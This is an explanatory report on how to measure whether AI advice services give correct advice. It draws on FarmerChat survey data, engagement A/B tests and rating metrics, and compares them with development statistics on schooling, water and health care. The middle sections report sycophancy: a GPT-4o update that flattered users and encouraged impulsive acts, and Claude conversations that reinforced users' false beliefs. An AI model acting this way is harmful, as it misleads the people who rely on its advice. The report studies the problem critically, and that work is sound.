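# Measuring Whether Deployed AI Advice Is Correct

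## The steps from asking an AI for advice to being better off

People ask AI assistants about illness, crops, money, school work and voting, and many of them act on the answers. Measuring whether this advice is correct means comparing the answers people receive from a service already in public use with a stated standard for what they should receive. Whether the advice helps is a separate question, because a correct answer may not help and a wrong one may do no harm. Most published statistics about these services are counts of users and conversations, which don't show whether the advice is correct or whether it helps.

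FarmerChat (earlier written Farmer.Chat) is a useful case because it has been measured in several ways. Digital Green, a non-profit that works on farming advice, built it for smallholders. A farmer types or speaks a question, or sends a photograph of a damaged plant, and a language model replies. In the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, research fellow Tim Ohlenburg and Digital Green's chief executive, Rikin Gandhi, report around 1.6 million farmers in six countries and 16 million interactions. They also report that fine-tuning (further training on specialist examples) raised average recall on one crop benchmark from 0.26 to above 0.5. In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice. Randomised trials, which decide by lot who gets the service, are under way.

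### What stands behind FarmerChat's figures

Sixteen million interactions among 1.6 million farmers is an average of ten each, but Ohlenburg and Gandhi do not define an interaction, and many of the farmers could have asked once and never come back. Neither number measures whether the replies were right, though the labels on such numbers can suggest that they do. *Our AI-Powered Agricultural Assistant*, a Digital Green Trust web page for the same app, lists 1.6 million queries answered next to 900,000 farmers "helped daily". At one query each per day, 900,000 farmers would reach 1.6 million queries in less than two days, so the 900,000 are presumably people who have signed up at some time.

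The recall figure is about the content of answers, but it is easy to misread as the share of answers that are right. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, explain how they obtained it. Agricultural experts corrected answers to real questions from farmers in Bihar, a state in eastern India. The researchers then used a language model to break each corrected answer into single facts, about nine per answer, such as the dose of urea for rice or the day on which to apply it. They broke the tested model's answer up in the same way and compared the two lists:

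- recall = expert facts that appear in the model's answer ÷ all expert facts
- precision = facts in the model's answer that match an expert fact ÷ all facts in the model's answer

Fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, raised its recall from 26.2% to 50.3% on 1,197 English-language questions kept out of the training. The average answer still left out about half of what the experts thought the farmer should hear. Precision fell from 64.3% to 53.3%, and relevance to the question from 94.4% to 87.5%. True statements that the experts happened to leave out also lower precision, so a precision of 53% does not mean that 47% of the statements were false. Singh and colleagues found few outright contradictions of the expert facts in answers to 200 pesticide questions, with rates of 1.4% for the fine-tuned system and 3.2% for the ordinary one, or roughly three cases and six.

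It is also unclear how far any of this applies to the app. The same paper describes the production service as looking up passages in a library of farming documents, but the paper's experiments did not include that set-up.

The "seven in ten" comes from 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). The firm phoned Kenyan users in July and August 2025, and 450 took part, a response rate of 19%. Half of them had been to a university or polytechnic. 70% said they had applied some of the app's advice in the past 30 days. People who like an app are probably more willing to spend 40 minutes on the phone about it, so the figure for all users may well be lower.

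The same survey contains a stricter test, which deserves more attention than the headline. Interviewers could see each farmer's last three questions to the app but not its replies. They asked whether the farmer remembered a question and what they had done about it, and analysts later compared the farmer's account with the stored reply. Of the farmers interviewed, 96% remembered a question and about two thirds said they had acted, but only 49% described an action that at least partly matched the reply. Among the 282 farmers whose actions the analysts compared, 39% had done what the app recommended, 41% had done some of it and 20% had done something else. Full matches therefore made up roughly a quarter of everyone interviewed. The app had advised one farmer in the "something else" group to set up a unit for rearing black soldier flies, and the farmer reported buying pesticide. Even a full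 match shows only that the farmer did what the app recommended, because 60 Decibels did not check whether the recommendations were sound.

Two trials are designed to test whether farmers do better with the app. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers one of them, which covers 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. The villages are split equally into four groups, which get FarmerChat, a motivational video, both or neither. Field staff help farmers install the app and phrase their questions, so the results may overstate the benefit to farmers who use it without help. The primary outcomes include use, knowledge and farming practice, while productivity and income are secondary. The trial runs until March 2027.

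The other trial, in Ethiopia, covers 317 villages and about 2,600 households and runs until January 2028, according to *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists file their plans in advance. The researchers calculate that they can reliably detect a rise in farm revenue only if it is about 21% or more. They could easily miss a gain of 10%, which would matter a good deal to a poor household. Neither trial had published results by early December 2026.

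Others have already written as if the results were known. Digital Green calls the telephone survey an "impact study" and says it shows that the approach "is working". Devex's *AI for agriculture* repeats the 70% figure and adds that the farmers' use of the advice is "leading to tangible livelihood improvements". In the survey, 78% of farmers said their season had gone much better because of the app, but there was no comparison group and nobody measured a harvest. Ohlenburg and Gandhi are more careful, and write that such self-reports are no substitute for a randomised trial.

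### The chain from need to benefit

A person who benefits from AI advice starts with a need and then completes six steps. People drop out at each one, and the FarmerChat material includes an example for most of these steps.

1. The person reaches the service. Some of the Kenyan farmers complained that the app does not work without a paid data bundle, and farmers who never got as far as opening it are missing from every percentage above.
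2. The person gets an answer. One woman sent a photograph of a diseased avocado and learned only that avocado "was not in the app".
3. The answer is correct. To illustrate a dangerous error, Singh and colleagues give a reply that recommends 5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water, where the right dose is 0.5 ml.
4. The person understands it. A farmer asked how many meals a day a dairy cow should have. The reply, as 60 Decibels print it, was two or three, with a note on what to feed. The farmer raised the amount of feed from 50 kg to 70 kg a day.
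5. The person acts on it. Of the 137 farmers who had not applied any advice, 19% gave lack of money as a reason and 7% could not get the recommended material. Most said they still meant to do it.
6. The person ends up better off than he or she would otherwise have been. A farmer who has always sprayed vegetables in the early morning, and who asks when to spray and hears "early morning", has received a correct answer and gained nothing by it.

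Here, advice means any answer that someone may act on, even if the question looks like a request for general knowledge. One Kenyan farmer asked FarmerChat about the benefits of bamboo and then set about planting more of it. Weather forecasts and market prices count because farmers rely on them when sowing and selling. A reply that nothing needs doing also counts. An answer with a disclaimer is still advice. When a farmer asked about a cow's bad ear, FarmerChat suggested garlic in warm oil and said to consult a local expert before trying any new treatment. The farmer used the garlic first and called the vet afterwards.

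A usage metric measures reach or engagement, such as weekly users, messages sent or the share of users who return, and it covers the first two steps of the chain. Correctness is whether an answer given to a particular user at a particular time and place meets a stated standard of accuracy and completeness. The definition includes time and place because the right answer can depend on both. Singh and colleagues note that advice on rice pests differs between Bihar and western Kenya, and that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance to the chemicals change within one to three years. Uptake is whether the user acts on the advice. An outcome is what happens to the user afterwards, such as recovery, yield, an exam score or money lost.

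Measuring the last step requires estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the AI advice. One farmer told 60 Decibels that his bean harvest had gone from one sack to two since he began to manure the soil and check its acidity. The app may have caused the increase, or well-timed rain may have also doubled the harvests of neighbours who have never heard of FarmerChat. Researchers can't observe the same farmer in the same season both with and without the advice, so they look for a comparison group of similar farmers who didn't receive it. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, created one by randomising the rollout of an advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India.

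Without the AI, farmers would usually still get some advice. The Kenyan users also named friends and family, extension workers (advisers who visit farms) and agricultural dealers as sources they trust. Only 61% of them said that all or most of the information they got from FarmerChat was new.

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is cheaper or quicker to measure. Every FarmerChat figure so far is a proxy for the farmer's welfare. Some proxies are unavoidable, since a harvest takes months and a trial takes years, but they become a problem when an organisation uses them to guide its decisions. The stated goal for FarmerChat in India on AIKosh, an Indian government platform for AI, is 1 million users by April 2026 and 5.5 million after that. A team could meet that goal even if the app's answers had become worse.

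### Why a high figure at one step does not carry over to the next

Part of the reason is that losses compound across the six steps. If nine in ten people get through each step, only about 53% (0.9⁶) of those with a need end up better off. The rest get nothing from the service, even though each step has a high success rate.

That calculation works only if each share is measured among the people who got through the previous step, and published figures rarely are. Suppose that 70 of 100 farmers receive a correct answer and 70 of the 100 act on their answer. The number who act on a correct answer could be as high as 70, or as low as 40 if all 30 farmers with a wrong answer act on it. To find the actual number, someone has to follow the same farmers through both steps. Nobody can do this calculation for FarmerChat, because its recall figure comes from questions asked in Bihar and its uptake figure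 from users in Kenya.

An improvement at one step can also make the next step harder. The fine-tuned model in the Bihar experiment achieved higher recall by putting about 40% more facts into each response. In Kenya, 36% of the farmers found at least some of the app's information hard to understand, and 22% of those who gave reasons said there was too much of it. One man complained that he had asked a specific question about cattle and had to find time to read a long reply. It is still unknown whether fuller answers lead fewer people to act correctly, and researchers cannot find out by testing recall alone.

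According to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, early observations from user tests in India and Kenya show that farmers trust FarmerChat more when its advice agrees with their own experience and with what other advisers tell them. This is a sensible way to treat a new source, but it means that people may most readily follow the advice that adds least to what they already know. Uptake may therefore be high even when the benefit is small.

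A failure at one of these steps sometimes protects people. One of the Kenyan farmers said he checks the app's recommendations with the agrovet, the local farm supplies dealer, before applying them. If the app recommended a tenfold overdose and the dealer talked him out of it, a survey would record a failure of uptake even though his crop was safe. High uptake is good only to the extent that the answers are right. The cow that was given 20 kg of extra feed a day because of a misunderstanding went from 18 litres of milk to 22, according to the farmer, but nobody asked whether the extra milk covered the cost of the feed.

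Evaluators have begun to separate the steps. *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (Sheng Chia and Ohlenburg, 2026) sorts evaluations into four levels, from the model to development outcomes. Health statisticians have a related measure, effective coverage, which is the share of people in need of a service who gain the intended benefit from it. Separating the steps helps evaluators avoid assuming that a better answer leads to a better result. Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer tested one version of that assumption in a large randomised trial and found that crop advice based on photographs of farmers' own fields did no better than generic advice. Much of the enthusiasm for AI in farming, however, rests on the idea that tailored advice will do better. In the trial, farmers who engaged more with either kind of message had better results, though keen farmers might have done better anyway.

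## What user counts, retention and ratings record

The best-known figures about AI assistants are user counts. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, gives a "collective" total of 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that the app had 650 million in the third quarter of 2025.

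The two totals are further apart than they look, because someone who opens an app on one day in a month counts as a monthly user but as a weekly user in only one of the weeks. Gemini's billion monthly users could correspond to anywhere from about 230 million weekly users, if each opened it on a single day and the days were spread evenly, to a billion, if they all opened it every week. A daily figure would narrow the range, but Rijo notes that Alphabet did not give one.

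Some published figures are even vaguer. CTV News quoted an OpenAI post from earlier in 2026 that mentions "more than one billion active users" without specifying whether they were active weekly or monthly. In Google's *Q4 earnings call*, the chief executive reported "significantly higher engagement per user", which could mean more days of use, more messages or longer sessions.

None of these numbers depends on what the assistant replied. According to Rijo, people with free Gemini accounts lost access to the Flash and Pro models on 9 October 2026 and could use only Flash-Lite. The answers they get may have become worse, but each person still counts as one monthly user.

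### How companies compute the common figures

Definitions vary from company to company, but the usual ones are these:

- weekly or monthly active users = people (often, in practice, accounts) with at least one recorded action in 7 or about 30 days
- retention = people who are active again after a stated interval ÷ people who started at the same time
- conversation length = messages ÷ conversations
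- containment rate = conversations that end without a transfer to a human ÷ all conversations
- resolution rate = conversations that the company counts as solved ÷ all conversations
- thumbs-up rate = thumbs up ÷ all ratings
- net promoter score = percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 − percentage who answer 0 to 6, when asked how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend the service

Small choices in these definitions can greatly change the result. If 100 people install an app on the same day, 15 might open it on the thirtieth day and 40 at some time after that, so the company could report retention of 15% or 40%. If 1,000 answers receive 40 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, the thumbs-up rate is 80% of ratings but 4% of answers. A net promoter score of 30 could come from 50% enthusiasts and 20% detractors, or from 30% enthusiasts and no detractors.

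Containment and resolution are used mostly in customer service, and they sound the closest to measuring correctness. Containment counts everyone who didn't reach a human, including people who tried to reach one and failed. Some services measure resolution by asking users whether their problem is solved. Others count a conversation as resolved if the user doesn't write again within a set time, such as three days.

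### Three users with the same record

Suppose three farmers each ask an assistant how much imidacloprid to mix into a litre of water. The right dose is 0.5 ml. The first farmer reads "0.5 ml" and goes off to spray. The second gets a page of sound advice on pest control, can't find the dose, and asks a dealer instead. The third reads "5 ml" and leaves as satisfied as the first.

For each of the three farmers, the event log records one user, one question, one answer, no rating and no transfer to a human. All three are weekly users, and the company can count all three conversations as contained and resolved. Retention may add to the confusion, because the first farmer has no reason to return once the pests are gone, while the third may come back the next day to ask why the plants look ill and so count as retained.

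If the company also stores the answers, a reviewer who knows the right dose could pick out the third farmer's answer. The reviewer couldn't pick out the second farmer's, because the stored text is the same whether a farmer reads all of it or stops halfway.

Austin Henley, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and used to work at Microsoft, describes a misleading usage count in *Evaluating your AI models in the wild* (2024). A small group of users had received a new AI feature and were each using it several times, which looked encouraging. When the team logged more detail, it found that people were accepting the AI's suggestions and immediately undoing them. They used the feature again because the first attempt had not been good enough.

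Time spent is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI has cited total time spent in ChatGPT, four times that of the next largest AI app, as a sign of momentum. That total includes useful work, but presumably also time people spend repeatedly rephrasing a question, and it doesn't separate the two.

### What an engagement experiment estimates

Companies usually also run an A/B test before they release a new model. They randomly assign some users to the new model and others to the old one, then compare how much the two groups use it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation for a Meta product that lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test ran for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

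Let Yᵢₜ be 1 if user i was active in period t of the test and 0 if not, let T be the number of periods, and let Sᵢ be the user's total activity over the whole test. For a group of n users:

- breadth = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ Yᵢₜ
- depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ ÷ (number of users with Sᵢ > 0)
- lift = 100 × (new group's figure ÷ old group's figure − 1)

If the periods are days, someone active on three days of seven adds 3/7 to the sum for breadth. Depth is the average activity of those who used the product at least once.

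Because assignment was random, the increase in breadth is a sound estimate of a causal effect, unlike most figures about AI advice. But the comparison is with the previous model rather than with no AI, and the outcome measured is activity over one week.

Depth is harder to interpret because it leaves out people who never used the product, and the new model can change who those people are. Suppose 500 people in the old group send ten messages each, so depth is 10. In the new group, 500 people do the same, and the new model also attracts 100 others who send two messages each. Depth falls to 5,200 ÷ 600, or about 8.7, which is a lift of −13%, although nobody uses the product less. A model that drives away occasional users can raise depth for the same reason. Dividing by everyone in the group, active or not, would avoid the problem.

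Nie and colleagues report gains for seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the product's launch in July 2024. The fourteenth version raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. Some gains had little to do with what the characters said. For example, letting users ask for pictures in the chat raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version.

The same paper includes test scores for the seventh version, the last before launch, which Meta had built on its general-purpose model Llama 3.1 70B. This version scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for the original model. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. Any retraining for small talk might make a model somewhat worse at mathematics, so these results don't prove that the pursuit of engagement caused the drop. They do show that a company can improve a model for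 its users' favourite purpose while the model gets worse at questions with right answers. An A/B test on breadth and depth would not detect this decline unless the decline changed how much people chatted.

Even a week is too long for some purposes, since developers have more candidate models than they can test on users. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe how another team at Meta predicts the result of an A/B test before running it. The method has three steps:

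1. The team trains a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user will come back for a new session within six hours.
2. Each candidate model answers 4,832 fixed test cases, and the classifier scores the replies.
3. A formula fitted to earlier experiments converts the difference in scores, together with a few other facts about the models, into a predicted change in seven-day engagement.

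The researchers then checked the predictions against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The full method predicted a clear rise or fall in 75 of them. It was right in 58, and in the other 17 the experiment found no clear change. With the classifier's score alone, only 24 of 72 predictions were correct, and 31 were in the wrong direction.

Those 31 errors all came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers, where predicted six-hour returns almost always gave the wrong direction for the difference in seven-day engagement. The classifier may have misjudged replies from models unlike those in its training data, or six-hour returns and seven-day engagement may diverge. Li and colleagues did not test these two explanations separately. Either way, the proxy predicted engagement badly until the team corrected it against experiments. Nobody has made a similar correction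 for inferring correct advice from engagement, which is a much larger step. The paper states that "Engagement is not user welfare" and that a six-hour return may mean that the assistant was useful or that it was not.

### What people reward with a thumbs up

Ratings come from the people who received the advice, but few people give them. Henley says that fewer than 10% of users click the thumbs buttons and calls the data biased and noisy. If 50 of 1,000 users rate an answer and 40 of them like it, the share of all 1,000 who liked it could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

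People also rate some moments in a conversation more than others. Nie and colleagues found that users often ignored a clarifying question and gave their thumbs up to the final, concrete answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs favoured long replies over questions. This bias is serious for advice, because a doctor or an agronomist often has to ask something before they can answer correctly. Users also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied a lot by type of conversation, for instance between romantic role play and requests for images. A company's thumbs-up rate can therefore rise because people have started using the product for different things.

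In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, showed what can happen when user ratings carry too much weight. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update combined several changes. One added users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to raise. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

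OpenAI's usual checks had not stopped the release. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

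OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, not just the use of thumbs feedback, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy, though each change had looked beneficial. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, as intended, but OpenAI mistakenly treated the result as evidence that the model was good for them. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

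In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked beyond that one bad update for a similar pattern in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used a language model to flag conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements borrowed from the AI, or with decisions the AI had in effect made. In the false-belief group, the most common mechanism was Claude agreeing too readily with what the user already thought. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe flag of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline.

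This is close to the comparison needed, because it sets users' ratings against a separate judgement of the same conversations. However, the flags mark potential for harm rather than wrong answers. The grader's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level difference can decide whether a conversation is flagged. The flags were also most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people may rate more generously. A cleaner test would have experts mark answers to factual questions as right or wrong, then compare users' ratings of the right and wrong answers.

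A rating given before the user acts on advice can't reflect how the advice turned out. A farmer can rate a recommended dose as soon as it appears on the screen, days before seeing from the crop whether it was right. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages Claude drafted and later returned to say they regretted it. Others who regret acting on advice may never return to say so, so the researchers treat their counts of actual harm as a lower bound.

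### When a usage metric is the right one

User counts are still worth collecting, because advice that nobody reads can't help anyone. A team that measures only correctness could perfect a service that farmers can't open on a cheap phone. The counts are also quick to collect and cost almost nothing. An A/B test takes a week, while the trials of FarmerChat run into 2027 and 2028, by which time its developers will probably have replaced the model several times.

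Return visits are also some evidence of quality, but how much depends on the subject. Someone who follows instructions for fixing a computer finds out within minutes whether they worked, and can blame the right source if they didn't. If many of these users keep coming back with new problems, the instructions are probably decent. With retirement savings or soil acidity, a bad result may take years to appear and have many other possible causes, so return visits are very little evidence of quality. Thumbs-down ratings are worth reading in either case, and OpenAI still thinks that one usually means something went wrong.

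Better behavioural measures exist where people use the advice inside the product. Henley recommends tracking what people do with an AI's suggestion after they accept it. If they keep it for a while, it was probably good, and if they delete it immediately, it probably wasn't. A company can do this for a line of code but not for a dose of insecticide, because it can't see what the farmer mixes.

Usage metrics are the right measure for questions about use, such as whether older people have taken up a service or whether an update has broken the app. They also suit comparisons where the answers stay the same and only access changes, for example when a service with sound answers adds voice input. For entertainment products like Meta's characters, engagement is much closer to the goal, though people can spend more time on something than they would like.

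Counts are also necessary for judging the scale of a problem measured in another way. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. They calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations among them.

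## How development statistics came to separate access from quality

For decades, governments and aid agencies counted children in school, households with a protected water source and patients who reached a clinic, and treated the totals as measures of learning, safe water and health. People now make the same mistake with AI user counts. When researchers later tested the children, the water and the care, they found large shortfalls, and statisticians built indicators that include quality.

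### Schooling and learning

In a background paper for the World Bank, Evans and Yuan (2017) call the growth of schooling over the previous 25 years unprecedented. Economists who compared countries' human capital (the skills and health that make people productive) mostly relied on the average number of years that people had spent in school. As Filmer, Rogers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS)*, point out, students with the same number of years often differ vastly in what they have learned. They propose a measure that combines the two, which the World Bank calculates as follows:

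- learning-adjusted years = expected years of school × (average test score ÷ 625)

According to NORRAG's *Mind the Learning Gap*, the World Bank originally calculated expected years of schooling by adding up the enrolment rates at each age from 4 to 17. If a country enrols every child aged 6 to 13 and a third of those aged 4, 5 and 14 to 17, it has 8 + 6 × ⅓ = 10 expected years. The test score is a national average on a scale that combines several international tests, and 625 stands for an advanced level of learning. If the country's average score is 400, its 10 expected years become 10 × 400 ÷ 625 = 6.4 learning-adjusted years.

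The adjustment can change how countries compare. *Does Education Need a QALY and Is LAYS It?*, a Center for Global Development blog post from about 2019, compares Ghana and Eswatini. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a health measure that combines length and quality of life.) Children could expect almost 12 years of school in Ghana and about 8 in Eswatini, but both countries had around 5.5 learning-adjusted years. Ghana's average score must therefore have been a little under half of the benchmark, and Eswatini's about 70% of it. Rich countries lose years too. Switzerland's 13.3 expected years fall to 11.1, according to an article from the Graduate Institute in Geneva.

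The formula is still used. The World Bank's *The Human Capital Index Plus (HCI+)* (2026) gives low-income countries an average education score of 52 out of a possible 188, compared with 152 for high-income countries, and attributes most of the variation to learning. Researchers also use learning-adjusted years to compare projects. *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently* (2023) reports that many projects are not cost-effective, but some of the best provide the equivalent of more than three years of high-quality education for as little as $100 per child.

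But multiplying years by scores means deciding how much learning is worth a year of school. In the example above, either an eleventh year at the same score or 40 more points on the test with no extra schooling would raise the total from 6.4 to 7.04. The Center for Global Development post objects that nobody has shown the two are worth the same. It finds no relationship among poorer countries between average test scores and how much an extra year of school raises wages. School also has benefits that tests don't measure, such as better child health and later marriage. A scholarship that keeps girls in school for two more years would count for less in Malawi than in Kenya because average scores are lower in Malawi, even if the girls benefited equally.

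The ratio also depends on where the test scale starts. A score of 400 represents 64% as much learning as 625 only if zero means no learning, and test scales have no natural zero. The World Bank's *Reproducibility Package for the Human Capital Index Plus* lists 200 as the lowest score, so for a country at the bottom, 32% of its school years still count. If learning were measured from 200 instead, the 10 years in the example would become 10 × 200 ÷ 425, or about 4.7. Filmer and colleagues report that their comparisons between countries hold up under different ways of adjusting for learning, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the adjusted number of years.

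The weakest part of the measure is the test data. Many poorer countries have not taken part in the main international tests, so the World Bank converts their regional results using countries that took two tests. For some West African scores, the conversion goes through Togo, then Mauritius, then Botswana. Seven countries later took a version of the international PISA test, and the blog post converts their new results to the World Bank's scale. Cambodia scored around 100 points lower than in the World Bank's data, and Senegal and Zambia more than 50 points lower. With the new scores, these countries would have lost between 1 and 1.5 learning-adjusted years of schooling.

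An error of that size is serious, but the older measure has a larger one built in. Counting only years means assuming that every country has the same ratio, which the test results clearly contradict.

### Drinking water

The Millennium Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted around 2000, included a target to halve the share of people without sustainable access to safe drinking water by 2015. Testing water in every country was too expensive, so the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, which monitor progress together, counted people who used an "improved" source. Improved sources, such as piped supplies, boreholes and covered wells, are built in a way that should keep out contamination, especially faeces. An interviewer can usually classify a household's source with a question or two.

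In March 2012 the two agencies announced that the world had met the target in 2010, five years early, with 89% of people using an improved water source. They warned in their report that this figure probably overstated how many people had safe water, because a protected well can still be contaminated.

Other researchers were testing the water itself, usually for *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that indicates faeces. Robert Bain and colleagues combined many such studies in 2014 and estimated that 1.8 billion people were using a contaminated source, more than twice the number who lacked an improved one. Improved sources were still much less likely to be contaminated than unimproved ones, so the count of people using them was a fair guide to relative risk, but it was a mistake to treat all of those people as having safe water.

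The Sustainable Development Goals, which followed in 2015, use a stricter category called "safely managed" drinking water. It requires an improved source that is:

- on the premises
- available when needed
- free of faecal contamination and of priority chemicals, mainly arsenic and fluoride

In the first global estimates, for 2015, 89% of people had at least a "basic" service (an improved source within a 30-minute round trip), but only 71% had safely managed water. Contamination doesn't account for all of the difference, because a clean well down the road also fails the new standard.

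Some household surveys now include a water test. The interviewer passes 100 ml through a filter, keeps the filter warm and counts the bacterial colonies a day or so later. But a sample shows only that day's water quality, and a well that is clean in the dry season may be contaminated after heavy rain.

The national figures can also overstate the share of people whose water meets all three requirements. The data on each requirement often come from different sources, so WHO and UNICEF use the lowest of the three shares. If 80% of people have water on the premises, 70% have it when needed and 60% have uncontaminated water, the published figure would be 60%, but the share who have all three could be as low as 10%. FarmerChat's separate figures for recall and uptake have the same problem.

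### Health care and the coverage cascade

Health agencies traditionally counted contacts, such as the share of women who saw a midwife during pregnancy. In 1978, T. Tanahashi published a framework for following patients after they reach a clinic, but researchers then defined and measured "effective coverage" in many incompatible ways. In 2019, WHO and UNICEF brought together 98 experts to agree on a definition for the health of mothers and children.

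The result, set out by Marsh, Muzigaba and colleagues (2020), in *Effective coverage measurement in maternal, newborn, child, and adolescent health and nutrition*, is a cascade of seven steps. For routine childbirth care they are:

1. **Target population:** all pregnant women and girls.
2. **Service contact coverage:** those who go to a health facility to give birth.
3. **Input-adjusted coverage:** those whose facility has skilled staff, equipment, drugs and a working system for referring emergencies.
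4. **Intervention coverage:** those who actually receive the services, such as monitoring of the baby's heartbeat.
5. **Quality-adjusted coverage:** those who receive them on time, respectfully and according to guidelines, without unnecessary or harmful treatment.
6. **User adherence-adjusted coverage:** those who also follow instructions, for example by staying for the checks after birth.
7. **Outcome-adjusted coverage:** those for whom both mother and baby end up healthy.

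Every figure is a share of the target population, not of the people who completed the previous step. If 90% of women reach a facility and half of those receive care that meets the guidelines, quality-adjusted coverage is 45%. A manager can find the largest drop between two steps and work on that.

Effective coverage is ideally the last step, but Marsh and colleagues recommend measuring it only where an outcome clearly results from one service. For children with HIV, for example, a blood test can show whether the drugs are suppressing the virus. A check-up in pregnancy, however, includes many small interventions, and a healthy birth also depends on many other things. For services like this, they recommend stopping at quality-adjusted coverage and using it as a proxy for effective coverage.

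The paper also notes that people can get well without any care, or after bad care. This caveat deserves more emphasis than the paper gives it, because a child who would have recovered anyway but receives good treatment counts as a success at step 7. Even with data on every step, the cascade therefore doesn't estimate what would have happened without treatment. It relies on earlier trials to show that the treatment works.

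Amouzou, Leslie and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition*, screened 8,103 publications and found 32 papers that reported both crude and adjusted coverage. The average gap between the two figures ranged from 10 to 38 percentage points, depending on the type of care. Individual gaps varied far more, and some exceeded 90 points. In some vaccination studies, the adjusted figure was higher than the crude one because blood tests found antibodies in more children than parents' reports of vaccination implied. Some of those parents may have forgotten a vaccination, and some children may have caught the disease itself.

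The size of the gap between access and quality depends heavily on what researchers include. *A rapid systematic review and evidence synthesis of effective coverage measures* (Exley, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) examined 64 measures from 33 studies of childbirth and child health. Researchers can adjust coverage in five ways beyond counting contact with a service, but 31 of the measures made only one adjustment and none made more than three. Only one study, from Mexico, used health outcomes, and it skipped the steps between contact and outcomes. Researchers checked anywhere from one to 127 items to judge whether a facility was ready to provide care. Nine measures of childbirth care covered buildings and infrastructure, using 13 different items between them, none of which appeared in all nine.

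A more recent study shows what a careful attempt involves. Sheffel, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Effective coverage for maternal health*, combined surveys of 27,887 women in seven countries with inspections of health facilities. In five of the countries, observers had also sat in on a total of 4,261 first pregnancy check-ups and recorded what staff did. The researchers then proceeded in three steps:

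1. They scored each check-up from 0 to 1, according to the share of recommended items that the woman received.
2. They averaged the scores for each type of facility in each region.
3. They gave each woman in the household survey the average score for the type of facility she had used, or 0 if she had received no qualified care, and averaged these scores across the country.

The share of women who had at least one check-up ranged from 80% in Bangladesh to 99% in Sierra Leone. Where the researchers had data on quality, coverage fell by an average of 52 percentage points between contact and the quality step. Staff almost always measured weight and blood pressure but often left out advice on diet and questions about earlier pregnancies. The women still reported high satisfaction, which Sheffel and colleagues attributed partly to politeness. Users who rate an AI's answer have less reason to be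 polite, but they often don't know what was left out either.

Quality-adjusted coverage is an average, so the drop of 52 points doesn't show how many women received bad care. Coverage would be 45% if every woman in a country had a check-up that included 45% of the recommended items. It would also be 45% if 45% of women received perfect care and the rest got nothing useful. These situations call for different remedies, and the average can't distinguish them. FarmerChat's average recall has the same limitation.

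A more basic doubt is whether the adjusted figures predict health any better, and Amouzou and colleagues found no study that had tested this. Women probably benefit from care that follows guidelines, but a long checklist may include many items that make little difference and give them the same weight as the few that save lives. Sheffel and colleagues weighted all items equally, partly because earlier work had found that other methods gave similar scores. This similarity shows that the score is stable, but not that it tracks health.

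Some of the people who developed the cascade are now cautious about it. In *Recommendations for Using Health Service Coverage Cascades to Measure Effective Coverage*, Strong, Konstantinou and colleagues (2024) say it is too early to use the cascade as a worldwide measure for mothers and children. They still recommend it to countries for planning and finding weak points.

### Why access came first

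Countries measure access more often than quality largely because it costs less. A school can count its pupils from a register, whereas measuring learning requires a test, people to administer it and a way to compare the results with other countries'. A woman can tell an interviewer whether she gave birth in a clinic, but Amouzou and colleagues note that such interviews do not correctly measure most of what staff did during labour. Measuring that requires observers, and few countries have paid for them. Sheffel and colleagues could find no observations of pregnancy care for two of the seven countries they studied.

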